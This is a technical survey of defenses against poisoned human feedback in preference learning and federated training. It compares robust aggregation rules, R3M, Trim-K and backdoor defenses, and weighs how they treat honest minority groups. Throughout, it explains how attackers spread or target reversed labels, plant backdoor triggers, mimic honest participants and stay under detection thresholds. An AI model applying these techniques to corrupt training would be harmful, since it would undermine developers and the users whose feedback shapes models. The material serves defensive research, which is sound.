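If all 200 false labels are in one group, that group's sign will almost certainly be positive, but each of the other four is equally likely to be positive or negative. All five are positive only about 6% of the time, so a unanimity rule usually stops the attack. If the attacker instead spreads the same 200 labels evenly, with 40 in each group, each group's sign is positive about 98% of the time. All five are then positive about 90% of the time, so the rule usually lets the attack through.

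The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get into several groups. An attacker needs people in most of the countries if developers verify where annotators live, but one person with several accounts may be enough if annotators only state their country. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that Facebook removed six billion fake accounts in 2019.

Clustering annotators by their ratings has a different weakness. Attackers who rate alike will tend to be confined to one cluster. But if every cluster counts equally, a very small number of attackers can have as much influence as a large group of other annotators.

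### Robust aggregation rules

Robust aggregation rules replace the average with something that a few false gradients can't move very far. Researchers developed most of them for federated learning, but they work the same way on groups of annotators:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter.
- The trimmed mean drops the b highest and b lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
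- Krum picks one group's whole gradient. It assumes that B of the d groups are corrupted, adds up each gradient's squared distances to its d − B − 2 nearest neighbors, and picks the gradient with the smallest total.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients.
- Clipping shortens every gradient that exceeds a length limit, then averages them.
- A majority vote on signs ignores sizes and moves each parameter by a fixed step in the direction that most groups want.

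The table shows these rules applied to groups A to E. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, Krum assumes one corrupted group, and clipping limits each gradient's length to the median of the five lengths.

| Rule | Accuracy, bluntness, avoiding the term | Corrupted groups tolerated out of d | Out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.40, 0.14, 0.178 | None | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.40, 0.30, 0.01 | Fewer than half | 2 |
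| Trimmed mean | 0.40, 0.27, 0.003 | The number dropped at each end | 1 |
| Krum | 0.40, 0.30, 0.01 | Fewer than (d − 2)/2 | 1 |
| Geometric median | 0.40, 0.30, 0.01 | Fewer than half | 2 |
| Clipping | 0.35, 0.19, 0.08 | No fixed number | – |
| Majority vote on signs | One step up on all three | Fewer than half, if honest groups agree | 2 |

A method that tolerates a corrupted group prevents that group from moving the result arbitrarily far from the honest gradients, but the result can still be wrong. If A and B both reported −5 for bluntness, the median would be −0.5, which is E's honest value. Two attackers out of five can move the median as far as the most extreme honest value, but no further.

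Krum tolerates fewer attackers because they can collude. With two assumed attackers among five groups, Krum compares each gradient with only its nearest neighbor. If two attackers send identical gradients, the distance between those gradients is zero, so Krum would pick one of them.

Clipping does not fail abruptly as attackers are added, but each one can still pull the average by up to a fifth of the length limit. If E reports −5 for bluntness, the average is 0.14 with clipping, compared with −0.76 without it.

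In the vote on signs, A, C and E outvote B and D on the term that offends E, so the model learns to avoid it at full speed. This result is odd because it depends mainly on A and C happening to have entries of 0.01 instead of −0.01. A single liar could reverse it, and even slight corruption can change a sign vote whenever honest groups are closely divided.

The coordinate-wise median, Krum and the geometric median all produce exactly A's gradient here. They would stop E if it were an attacker, but they also almost completely ignore E if it is honest.

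### Electing a sign for each parameter

FedSECA, the method of Benjamin and colleagues, is a more recent defense based on sign agreement. At each round, the server does the following:

1. For every pair of groups, calculate the share of parameters on which their signs match, minus the share on which they differ.
2. Give each group a concordance ratio. Count +1 for every group with which this number is positive (including the group itself) and −1 for every group with which it is negative, then divide by the number of groups. Replace negative results with zero.
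3. Shorten long gradients to the median length, cap each entry at the median size for that parameter, and set all but the largest 10% of each group's entries to zero.
4. For each parameter, hold a vote on the sign in which each group's vote counts in proportion to its concordance ratio. The winner is the elected sign.
5. Average the entries that have the elected sign and ignore the others.

The server can also add momentum. In the five-group example, A and C get a concordance ratio of 1, B and D get 0.6, and E gets 0.2. The 10% filter makes little sense for three parameters, and without it the update is about (0.34, 0.27, 0.01). The average excludes E's objection to bluntness, and the cap cuts E's 0.9 for the term to 0.01.

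The AND-mask leaves a disputed parameter unchanged, but FedSECA chooses one direction for the update and averages only the entries that agree with it, which is closer to majority rule than to consensus. Even a three-to-two split produces an update as large as if the two losing groups didn't exist.

Benjamin and colleagues compared FedSECA with plain averaging and ten other defenses on three image datasets. They divided CIFAR-10 among five participants, the satellite photographs of EuroSAT among seven, and the skin images of FedISIC among six. Two participants were corrupt in each case. The seven attacks ranged from reversed labels and exaggerated gradients to small, persistent shifts no larger than the disagreement among honest participants. The attackers could see every honest gradient and knew which defense the server used.

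The table shows F1 scores, which measure classification accuracy, with 1 being perfect. Each cell gives the score with no attack, then the score under the most damaging of the seven attacks.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | FedISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.88 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.01 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.89 / 0.02 | 0.97 / 0.02 | 0.72 / 0.00 |
| Krum | 0.76 / 0.02 | 0.54 / 0.41 | 0.22 / 0.06 |
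| Geometric median | 0.88 / 0.02 | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.67 / 0.04 |
| Unweighted sign vote | 0.82 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.75 / 0.00 |
| FedSECA | 0.81 / 0.72 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.51 / 0.45 |

FedSECA was the only method that never collapsed, but some of the others faced more attackers than they can tolerate. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean dropped only the highest and lowest of five values, although two participants were corrupt. Krum needs at least seven participants to tolerate two attackers. The failure of the geometric median is more informative, because two attackers out of five is within its limit. Its bounded error at each step was still enough to ruin training.

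With no attack, FedSECA scored 0.51 on the skin images, while plain averaging scored 0.77. Averaging also scored higher under four of the seven attacks. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that FedSECA removes fine details that help tell similar skin conditions apart.

Their tests on CIFAR-10 support the same explanation. When they removed the clipping, the cap and the 10% filter, the score with no attack rose from 0.81 to 0.88, the same as for plain averaging, so the sign election alone barely lowered the score. But without them, the small-shift attack reduced the score to 0.03, because the concordance ratio couldn't distinguish these attackers from honest participants. The weights did help against an attack that pushed directly against the honest average, where giving everyone an equal vote lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.02.

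The reversed-label attack is the closest to what annotators could do. Plain averaging performed fairly well under it, scoring 0.69, 0.89 and 0.59 on the three datasets. FedSECA scored 0.76, 0.94 and 0.52, which is slightly better on the first two datasets and worse on the third. Developers who compute the gradients themselves from annotators' labels have less to gain from FedSECA than developers whose server accepts gradients from strangers.

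FedSECA withstood corruption of up to 48% of 64 participants who had similar data. But comparing every pair of participants is slow. For a network with 11 million parameters, FedSECA took 12 seconds to combine the gradients of eight participants on an ordinary processor, while averaging took 0.35 seconds. With 256 participants, FedSECA took more than two hours.

Honest participants in all these experiments shared the goal of classifying images correctly, so a participant whose signs mostly disagreed with the others' was suspicious. Disagreement is much weaker evidence of an attack when people are expressing preferences.

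### Limiting the influence of suspicious labels

Rules that compare groups can't remove poisoned feedback that is present in every group. Other defenses work on individual preference comparisons and don't need to know who made them.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R3M. It adds a correction δ to each comparison in the Bradley-Terry model, so that the probability of the recorded choice becomes

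σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ).

A large δ lets the model treat a label as a mistake instead of changing the scores to fit it. To keep corrections rare, training adds a penalty of λ|δ| to the loss. The best correction is then

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − (r(chosen) − r(rejected)), 0).

Substituting this into the gradient shows that R3M gives each comparison its ordinary training weight, 1 − σ(lead of the chosen response), but caps that weight at λ. With λ = 0.2, a comparison in which the chosen response trails by three points has a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.95. R3M therefore clips the weight of individual labels, which limits the influence of choices that contradict the model's predictions, whether the person who made them was lying or honestly disagreed.

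Bukharin and colleagues prove that the reward model's error shrinks toward zero as the data grow, provided that the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the total. The proof therefore doesn't cover an attacker who controls a fixed share of the labels, such as 5%. It also sets the penalty so high that the best correction is always zero, which makes R3M identical to ordinary training. The proof thus shows that a small enough amount of corruption does little harm, but not that the corrections help.

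The experiments provide better evidence for the method. Bukharin and colleagues combined R3M with DPO and trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two sets of human preferences. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before preference learning. On dialogue, R3M won 64.1% of comparisons with that earlier model, and ordinary DPO won 59.9%. On summaries, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. With 800 test prompts, gaps of about four points are suggestive but not conclusive. R3M applied corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels.

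R3M also outperformed DPO when the researchers reversed some labels at random, but they didn't test a deliberate attack on the language models. In simulated robot control, they reversed the labels of the clearest comparisons. When they reversed a quarter of the labels, both methods essentially failed. R3M achieved 16–26% of the performance possible with a perfect reward, and standard training achieved 8–21%.

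Yang and colleagues designed their defense specifically for deliberate attacks. They consider a simple model in which a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing a label then changes that comparison's gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features, regardless of the model's current parameters. Before training starts, developers can therefore calculate how much damage each label could do. The method, Trim-K, discards the K comparisons that could do the most damage, without trying to guess which labels are false.

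For any set of up to K reversed labels, Yang and colleagues bound the distance between the gradient that Trim-K uses and the gradient from the complete, clean data. Suppose there are N comparisons, the discarded ones have a total impact of S, and the largest remaining impact is δ (not R3M's correction). The version of the bound that developers can compute is

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

With no defense, K reversed labels can change the average gradient by at most S/N, which never exceeds this bound. So the guarantee limits the damage but doesn't show that trimming reduces it. Yang and colleagues likewise state that their bounds don't rank the methods.

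Trim-K was tested on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit with 30% of the labels reversed. The table shows the KL divergence between each trained model and one trained on clean labels. A value of 0 means their probabilities are identical. Some versions add a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

| Method | Random labels reversed | Labels with the most impact reversed | Labels chosen to reach a target |
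|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO corrected for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K worked very well when the attacker reversed exactly the labels that Trim-K discards. Against the targeted attack, it discarded only 42% of the false labels, along with many good ones, and did worse than no defense. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement in that column. In the last row, the best method for random errors was by far the worst against a targeted attack, which is a reason to be cautious about defenses that assume honest mistakes.

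These defenses also distort training when little or none of the feedback is poisoned. Setting K to 30% on clean data produced a divergence of 0.018, and the penalty alone produced 0.069. In smaller experiments on three datasets, ordinary DPO stayed closer to the clean model than Trim-K with the penalty when a targeted attack hit 5% of labels (0.010–0.015 against 0.024–0.039). Trim-K with the penalty stayed closer once the attacker controlled 20%. The guarantees cover only models with fixed features, so they don't extend to fine-tuning a whole language model.

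Developers could combine the two kinds of defense by limiting suspicious labels inside each group and then comparing the groups' gradients. The first step would address poison spread across groups, and the second would address a group that attackers have taken over. Neither R3M nor Trim-K uses groups, so how well the combination would work is unknown.

### Whether large models are impossible to defend

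El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that no defense can make large models both accurate and secure, because they have so many parameters and learn from such varied users. They base this partly on a lower bound on the error of any aggregation rule.

If f of N groups are corrupt and honest gradients can have a length of up to Δ, no rule can guarantee an error below Δ × f/(N − f) in estimating the honest average, even when the number of corrupt groups is known. For example, suppose four groups report −1 for a parameter, one reports +1, and exactly one of the five is lying. If the lone group is lying, the honest average is −1. If one of the four is lying, it is −0.5. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so any estimate will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

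This applies directly to groups of annotators. Better algorithms can't remove the ambiguity, although knowing more about the groups might.

The effect of the number of parameters is less clear. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow with the square root of that number. They calculate that with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, no rule can guarantee a squared error below a million. But that total is spread over a trillion parameters, so it amounts to an error of about 0.001 per parameter when honest entries are around 1. As a share of Δ, the bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

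The error matters more when honest gradients mostly cancel out, because then the average is much shorter than the individual gradients. Some of this cancellation comes from having few labels per person, and pooling reduces that part. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite proofs that learning can be secure when most users are honest, have similar data and supply enough of it. Pooling can't remove real differences in values, so those differences limit the defense no matter how large the groups are.

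Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, makes a more specific case against large numbers of parameters. It concerns linear and logistic regression, trained using either clipping or the geometric median on the gradients of individual examples. Suppose there are H honest examples, P poisoned ones and D parameters, and the honest examples' features point in random directions. If

D ≥ 169 H²/P²,

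and there are enough honest data, attackers can almost always choose their examples so that training would stop at any model they like, if it got there. With one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, this takes about 1.7 million parameters.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so an honest example's gradient typically has only about 1/√D of its length in the direction that training should go, where D is the number of parameters. Attackers can point their gradients exactly where they want. With 10,000 parameters, one poisoned example can count as much as about 100 honest ones. Limiting the length of each gradient doesn't help, because the attackers' advantage comes from its direction.

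Preference learning resembles this setting in that training a Bradley-Terry reward model on fixed features is logistic regression on the differences between responses. With 4,096 features, typical for a language model with eight billion parameters, the formula gives a threshold of about one poisoned comparison for every five honest ones. However, the theorem also requires more than 200 million honest comparisons, far more than preference datasets usually contain. Hoang gives a variant for smaller datasets, but with 100,000 honest comparisons it would require over 600,000 poisoned ones. The constants may be much larger than necessary, so the effect could still appear in datasets of realistic size.

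A more important difference is that the theorem assumes attackers can choose the features. An annotator who picks between two supplied responses can only reverse the direction of an existing gradient, which Hoang estimates makes reversed labels √D times less harmful. The targeted attack in Yang and colleagues' smaller experiments is consistent with this. Its combined effect on the gradient missed the attacker's goal by almost 70% with 5% of the labels, and by 10–17% with 30%.

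The theorem also counts each example's gradient as a separate vote. If developers first average the gradients from many labels within each group, the random parts of the honest gradients largely cancel and the shared part remains. Attackers confined to one of five groups then contribute only one of the five gradients, however carefully they choose their examples. This limit doesn't hold if attackers are in every group.

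The argument is therefore strongest for systems where users write their own prompts and each user's feedback counts separately, and for federated systems that accept gradients from anyone. Hoang suggests training fewer parameters, which gives attackers fewer directions to exploit but also leaves the model less able to learn. LoRA fine-tuning already trains far fewer parameters.

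## How consensus rules treat minority groups

Defenses against poisoned feedback limit the influence of unusual gradients, which can also come from honest groups. Here, a minority group is one whose honest gradient differs from those of most other groups, even if it has more members than any of them.

In the five-group example, E is in the minority on bluntness because the other four groups outvote it, and on the insulting term because it is the only group that cares.

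The groups have a real conflict only over bluntness. Making the model blunter by the average amount, 0.14, leaves E worse off by 0.07 (the change the model gets times the change E wants) and the other four groups better off by a total of 0.17. Ignoring E's concern about the term leaves E worse off by 0.16 and spares the other four a total loss of about 0.002.

### A concern that nobody else shares

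When four groups are indifferent and a fifth, E, has a large gradient entry for a parameter, label noise determines the signs of the other four groups' entries. A mask that requires unanimity changes the parameter only when all four match E's sign, which happens in one step out of 16 on average. At τ = 0.6, the mask allows the change in six steps out of 16. In five of these, at least three of the four groups match E, and in the sixth, all four oppose it. The parameter moves in E's direction in all six because E's large entry dominates the average.

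With ten groups, the chances of the entry passing fall to one in 512 for the strict mask and about one in nine at τ = 0.6. Parascandolo and colleagues proved that the mask suppresses noise exponentially. That is useful when there is nothing to learn, but here the mask also suppresses the one entry that isn't noise.

Collecting more labels may not help. If B and D have a slight but real preference for keeping the term, more labels make the signs of their gradients more reliable, so the strict mask blocks E's change at nearly every step instead of 15 out of 16.

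Developers could count a group's sign only when its gradient entry clearly exceeds the noise, and treat the other groups as abstaining. E's objection to the term would then pass. But a single attacker could also change any parameter that the honest groups don't care about.

### What each rule gives E and A

The table shows the three parts of E's gain from each update, along with A's total gain for comparison. Gains are again measured by the dot product.

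| Rule | E: accuracy | E: bluntness | E: the term | E: total | A: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.160 | −0.070 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.204 |
| AND-mask, 5 of 5 | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| AND-mask, 4 of 5 | 0.160 | −0.070 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.202 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.160 | −0.133 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.240 |
| Median | 0.160 | −0.150 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.250 |

Every rule produces the accuracy that all five groups want, so the rules differ only in how they affect bluntness and the term. Under averaging, group E loses a little on bluntness and gains a lot on the term. The strict mask removes both the loss and the gain. The mask at τ = 0.6 removes only the gain, so E does worse under it than under averaging or the strict mask.

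The median and the trimmed mean are worst for E because they discard its entry on both disputed features. The model then becomes blunter at the majority's full pace. Dividing each total by the length of the update doesn't change E's ranking of the five rules.

A's ranking is nearly the reverse. A gains most from the median, which here equals A's own gradient, and least from the strict mask. Switching from the median to the average would reduce A's gain by 0.046 and increase E's by 0.231.

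*Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows that training with the median can permanently neglect a participant. In its example, three participants want a number x to be 1, 2 and 10, and each one's loss is half the squared distance from its target. At x = 2, they want changes of −1, 0 and +8. The median is zero, so training stops there, and it would do so even if the third participant wanted 1,000. Averaging would continue to 4.33.

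A majority vote on signs gets stuck at the same point because, as Chen and colleagues prove, it follows the sign of the median when the number of participants is odd. They suggest adding symmetric random noise to the gradients before the vote, which brings the expected median closer to the average but makes each update less reliable.

*Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes another way to make a sign vote reflect size. A participant with entry g votes to raise the parameter with probability (b + g)/2b, where b is at least as large as anyone's entry. If all four other groups leaned slightly against E on the term, with entries of −0.01 or −0.02, an ordinary vote would go four to one against E every time. With b = 0.9, E always votes to avoid the term while the others vote almost at random, so E's side wins about 68%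 of the time.

This creates a vulnerability to attackers. Jin and colleagues prove that the number of attackers their method can withstand is at most the absolute value of the sum of the honest entries, divided by b. For the term, this bound is less than one, so the method cannot withstand even a single attacker.

Plain averaging helped E only because E's entry for the term was so large, and it often fails minorities in practice. In experiments with groups drawn from opinion surveys, *APPA* (2026) reports that averaging the groups' rewards consistently disadvantaged the worst-served groups. Training on the lowest group's reward instead helped them but lowered overall alignment. *APPA*'s method gives more weight to groups that have had low rewards so far, and it improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28% over averaging. These results are the closest available to the case of disagreeing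 annotator groups, but they concern rewards and don't test a mask.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) found in *Ditto* that giving neglected groups more weight can make federated learning highly vulnerable to malicious participants, because the model may fit corrupted data as if it were merely rare. They conclude that fairness and robustness compete whenever participants with different data must share one model.

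### Reversing disputed updates

The AND-mask leaves a parameter unchanged when too few groups agree. The robust learning rate, a defense proposed by Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020) in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, instead moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average update. For each parameter, the server adds up the signs of the participants' updates, as the AND-mask does. If the absolute value of the total is at least a threshold θ, the server applies the average update as usual. Otherwise it applies the average update multiplied by −1.

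The method targets backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. For example, an attacker might add a small plus sign to pictures of sandals and label them as sneakers, so that the trained model misclassifies any sandal with a plus sign. Ozdayi and colleagues reason that attackers and honest participants must want opposite changes to at least some parameters. Reversing the update to those parameters should move the model away from what the attackers want.

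This worked very well when all honest participants had similar data. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.9%. The median and the sign vote did nothing to stop the same attack.

Reversing updates can harm honest participants who differ, as the five groups show. With θ = 3, accuracy (a total of 5) and bluntness (3) pass, but the term totals only 1, so the server reverses the term's average update of 0.178 and the model learns to use the term more. E's dot product with the resulting step is −0.07, so the step makes E worse off than no training would. A's is 0.20, about the same as under averaging.

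At θ = 4, the server also reverses the update for bluntness, and the model becomes less blunt against the wishes of four of the five groups. According to Ozdayi and colleagues, θ can range from one more than the number of attackers to the number of honest participants. For five groups with one attacker, that means 2 to 4, which allows both of these outcomes.

Two of the same researchers later measured the effect of differences between honest participants. In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, 2021), ten participants trained an image classifier, and one attacked it by adding a trigger to all its own pictures and labeling them as horses. The researchers varied how evenly they divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 among the participants. The table gives each result without the defense and then with it. The gap is the difference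 in accuracy, in percentage points, between the model's best and worst classes.

| Division of the classes | Accuracy | Backdoor success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most even | 75.7% / 74.1% | 89.7% / 20.2% | 35.2 / 45.5 |
| Less even | 74.6% / 69.4% | 90.4% / 13.3% | 32.0 / 63.1 |
| Most uneven | 71.8% / 57.1% | 91.5% / 29.9% | 56.5 / 90.3 |

With the most uneven data, the defense cut the backdoor's success from 91% to 30%, but overall accuracy fell from 72% to 57% and the gap widened from 57 to 90 points. A gap of 90 points means accuracy on the worst class was at most about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Looking only at overall accuracy can miss much of this. In the middle row, it fell by only five points while the gap nearly doubled.

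The results for Fashion-MNIST were milder. The defense almost eliminated the backdoor at every setting, and the gap grew substantially only with the most uneven data, from 34 to 52 points. Some CIFAR-10 results varied a lot between the five runs. At the most uneven setting, the standard deviation of the gap was 21 points without the defense but only about one point with it.

These groups are classes of images, not people with different values. The likely mechanism applies to people too, since a class that few participants hold resembles a concern that few groups share. But every image had a correct label, so the lost accuracy was clearly a mistake. When groups of annotators disagree, developers have no such standard for deciding how much a minority should have received.

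### Bias with no attacker present

Robust rules can also exclude honest participants when nobody is attacking. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports Touat and Bouchenak's finding that such rules may filter out honest participants with statistically rare data, especially minority groups. *BOBA* (Bao and He, 2022) calls this selection bias because the rule repeatedly selects some honest participants over others.

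In one experiment, 100 honest participants each held only a few of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Plain averaging reached 70.2% accuracy, Krum 32.6%, and the median 19.7%. With the median, accuracy on the worst-affected class was 81.4 percentage points lower than with averaging.

The geometric median did far better, with 69.9% accuracy and a largest loss of 4.1 points. Bao and He explain that it amounts to a weighted average that gives every participant some weight, so it doesn't drop useful ones. This protection can become negligible when there are few groups, as in the five-group example, where the geometric median was practically identical to A's gradient.

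The median's problem was also much milder on a dataset of news articles, where it reached 82.9% accuracy and averaging reached 88.3%. The harm therefore depends heavily on both the rule and how the data differ.

Bao and He's remedy, BOBA, relies on each honest gradient in this setting being approximately a mixture of the gradients for the individual classes. The server first finds the small set of directions that best fits most of the gradients and removes everything else. It then uses a few labeled examples of each class to estimate every participant's mixture, and rejects participants whose estimated share of some class is strongly negative. On CIFAR-10, BOBA reached 69.6% accuracy with no attack and 68.2% under the worst of three attacks.

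Applying BOBA to annotators would require developers to list every point of view in advance and collect examples of each. Feedback from a group they hadn't thought of might not fit any mixture of those views, so BOBA could weaken or reject it. The method also requires each class to have enough honest participants to outweigh the attackers. Its guarantee would not cover a minority smaller than the assumed number of attackers.

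### Who lost influence among hospitals

Developers who group annotators by country or language may have only a few groups, so their situation is closer to that of hospitals training a model together than to benchmarks with 100 participants. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) audited eight rules in 54,214 training runs on three medical datasets: heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions, and skin lesions at six centers.

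Malkani tested plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, two extensions of Krum (Multi-Krum and Bulyan), the geometric median, and centered clipping, which limits how far each update can lie from a reference point and then averages the results. Some versions counted every hospital equally, and others gave more weight to hospitals with more data.

Some of the rules can't work with only four hospitals. Bulyan needs at least seven participants to tolerate one attacker, and Krum and Multi-Krum need at least five. Dropping the highest and lowest of four values turns the trimmed mean into the median.

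Malkani then measured each hospital's influence on the combined update when all the hospitals were honest. A value of 1 means a hospital had an equal share. The table shows which hospital or region had the least influence under each rule.

| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Switzerland, 0.49 | South, 0.64 | Center 0, 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Switzerland, 0.49 | South, 0.80 | Center 0, 0.63 |
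| Geometric median | Switzerland, 0.66 | West, 0.40 | Center 0, 0.43 |
| Centered clipping | Switzerland, 0.64 | West, 0.87 | Center 0, 0.83 |

Switzerland was the smallest of the four heart hospitals, with 30 patients in the training data. But West and South were the second and third largest of the six cancer regions, and Center 0 supplied 53.4% of the skin images. On all three datasets, these rules tended to give less influence to hospitals whose updates were further from the rest, whatever their size. The smallest skin center had more than one and a half times an equal share of the influence under the median and the geometric median.

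Reducing an atypical hospital's influence didn't always worsen results. On heart disease, replacing the average with the median raised overall accuracy from 70.9% to 72.8% and accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 69.8%. On skin lesions, the same change lowered the overall score from 49.6% to 44.3% and the worst center's score from 43.8% to 37.1%. Developers therefore need to measure how well the model serves each group as well as how much each group influences the update.

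When everyone was honest, centered clipping stayed within 0.2 points of plain averaging on two datasets and beat it by 2.5 points on heart disease, probably because it shortens unusual updates instead of discarding them. Even with ordinary clipping, E's dot product in the five-group example is 0.12, six times its value under the median.

### Weighting by data and leaving hospitals out

Under plain averaging, giving larger hospitals more weight improved average results on all three datasets, but it could hurt the worst-served hospital. On the heart disease dataset, average accuracy rose from 70.9% to 74.3%, while the worst-served hospital's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 63.0%.

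Combining these weights with the median was much worse. A weighted median sorts the hospitals' values for a parameter and takes the one at which the running total of weights reaches half. If one hospital has more than half the weight, the result is always that hospital's value. Center 0 had more than half the weight in the skin data, so the weighted median gave it complete control, and the weighted geometric median gave it almost complete control. Center 1's accuracy fell to 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under weighted averaging.

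The same could happen to annotators if more than half of the comparisons came from one language. A sign-agreement mask would have a related problem if developers weighted each group's vote by its amount of data. At τ = 0.6, any group with more than 20% of the weight could block any update on its own, while smaller groups could do so only together.

Malkani recommends choosing or trimming updates with equal votes before applying any weights. When Center 0 attacked, the trimmed mean built this way lost 3.0 points to the attack itself, while the weighted median lost 25.1.

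If a large hospital turns malicious, training also loses its honest data. To separate this loss from the effect of the attack, Malkani ran a control that repeated the training without that hospital, while the remaining hospitals processed the same batches in the same order. The drop from full honest training to training without the hospital measures the effect of losing its data, and any further drop when the hospital attacks measures the effect of the attack.

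When Cleveland, the largest heart hospital, attacked, accuracy under the equal-vote median fell by almost 19 points. The control showed that the missing data accounted for the whole drop, so the median had contained the attack. The drop also shows how much accuracy can be lost when an honest participant is excluded entirely.

Malkani also tested the models trained without a hospital on that hospital's patients. Some hospitals lost a lot by staying out, up to 34.4 points on heart disease and 42.0 on skin lesions. But under the weighted median and geometric median, Centers 1 to 5 lost at most 0.7 points, because Center 0 already determined the result. Developers could run the same test with annotators by training one model with E's feedback and one without it, then testing both on comparisons that E's members had set aside. If the difference is close to zero, E gains almost nothing by taking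 part. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that unfair exclusion can erode trust and discourage participation.

In one attack, the attacker shifted each parameter by one standard deviation of the honest updates so that its own update looked ordinary. In the heart disease experiment, this lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points under the median, a robust rule, but by 0.3 points under averaging. When honest participants differ, an attacker's update is harder to detect, and the median can amplify small shifts near the middle.

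The audit covered simple linear models, and some test groups were tiny. South had only four deaths in its test data. The hospitals also agreed on what a correct diagnosis was and differed mainly in their patients. The finding about weighted medians holds for any groups because it follows from the definition, but the size of the losses could be quite different for people who disagree about values.

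### When a veto protects a minority

Defenders of strict masks can reply that a minority needs protection from the majority's updates as much as it needs influence of its own. At τ = 1, E's opposition alone stops the model from becoming blunter. Averaging still makes the model blunter, and the median does so as fast as the majority's gradients alone would.

E does better under the strict mask than under averaging if averaging would make it lose more where the majority outvotes it than it would gain where it alone cares. In the example, averaging makes E lose 0.07 on bluntness and gain 0.16 on the term, so E does better with averaging. If E's entry for the term were 0.3 instead of 0.9, the gain would be only 0.017, and E would do better with the strict mask. E does equally well under both rules when the entry is about 0.6. A strict mask therefore suits a minority that mainly wants to prevent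 changes, while a minority with a few strong requests that others don't mind does better with averaging.

The mask also protects E only if E counts as a group and the threshold is strict. If the groups were five countries and E's members were outnumbered in each, or if τ were 0.6, the mask would make the model blunter.

Even with a veto, noise lets some of the majority's updates through. With 100 labels per group and the signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 used earlier, E's sign is wrong in 16% of steps. The other four groups are all correct together in about half of steps, so the unwanted change passes in roughly 8% of steps. If developers apply the mask before Adam, the optimizer's rescaling could raise the parameter's speed to more than a quarter of its unmasked speed. A larger batch of 400 labels per group lets the change pass in only about 2% of steps.

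A veto helps E only if E can accept how the reference model already behaves. If that model often uses the insulting term, E needs the model to change, and B's entry of −0.02 is enough to block that change.

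## Telling an honest minority from an attacker

Suppose E's members sincerely find the term insulting, and their feedback produces the gradient (0.4, −0.5, 0.9). Now suppose attackers have taken over E and send the same gradient because they want the term gone for commercial reasons. The server receives identical gradients in both cases, so any rule that uses only the gradients must make the same update. Such a rule can't protect the honest members without also rewarding the attackers. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the rule would still make each possible update with the same probability in both cases.

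If E is honest, the server should use the plain average of all five groups, (0.40, 0.14, 0.178). If E is corrupt, it should use the average of the other four, (0.40, 0.30, −0.0025). The two averages are 0.24 apart, so any update misses at least one of them by 0.12 or more, about a quarter of the length of the plain average.

A developer who believes that E is corrupt with probability p could compromise by choosing the update with the smallest expected squared error. For the term, that update is 0.178(1 − p) − 0.0025p, which is 0.16 at p = 10% and 0.09 at p = 50%. But the developer can't infer p from the gradients, so it has to come from other information or an assumption. Choosing a robust rule amounts to making such an assumption. For example, the median's update of 0.01 is what a developer would choose if they were 93% sure that E was corrupt.

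### Whether attackers can afford to imitate a minority

The argument assumes that attackers send the same feedback an honest minority would, which limits what they can achieve. An attacker who wants the model to recommend a fraudulent website must ask for changes that no sincere group wants, and inspecting the labels might reveal this. An attacker who imitates an honest minority perfectly only adds weight to a view that some people really hold. The argument is therefore strongest for disputes about politics, taste or products, where attackers and honest people may want the same thing.

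Attackers can still do damage by giving one honest participant's update extra weight. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested an attack called "mimic", in which every corrupt participant copies the same honest one. With five corrupt participants out of 25, the copied update gets 24% of the weight under plain averaging. It would get 5% if only the 20 honest participants were counted. When participants held different handwritten digits, the trained model reached 92.7% accuracy with averaging, 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum. When their data were similar, accuracy stayed above 90% under every rule. A server could look for exact duplicates, but attackers could disguise them by adding a little noise.

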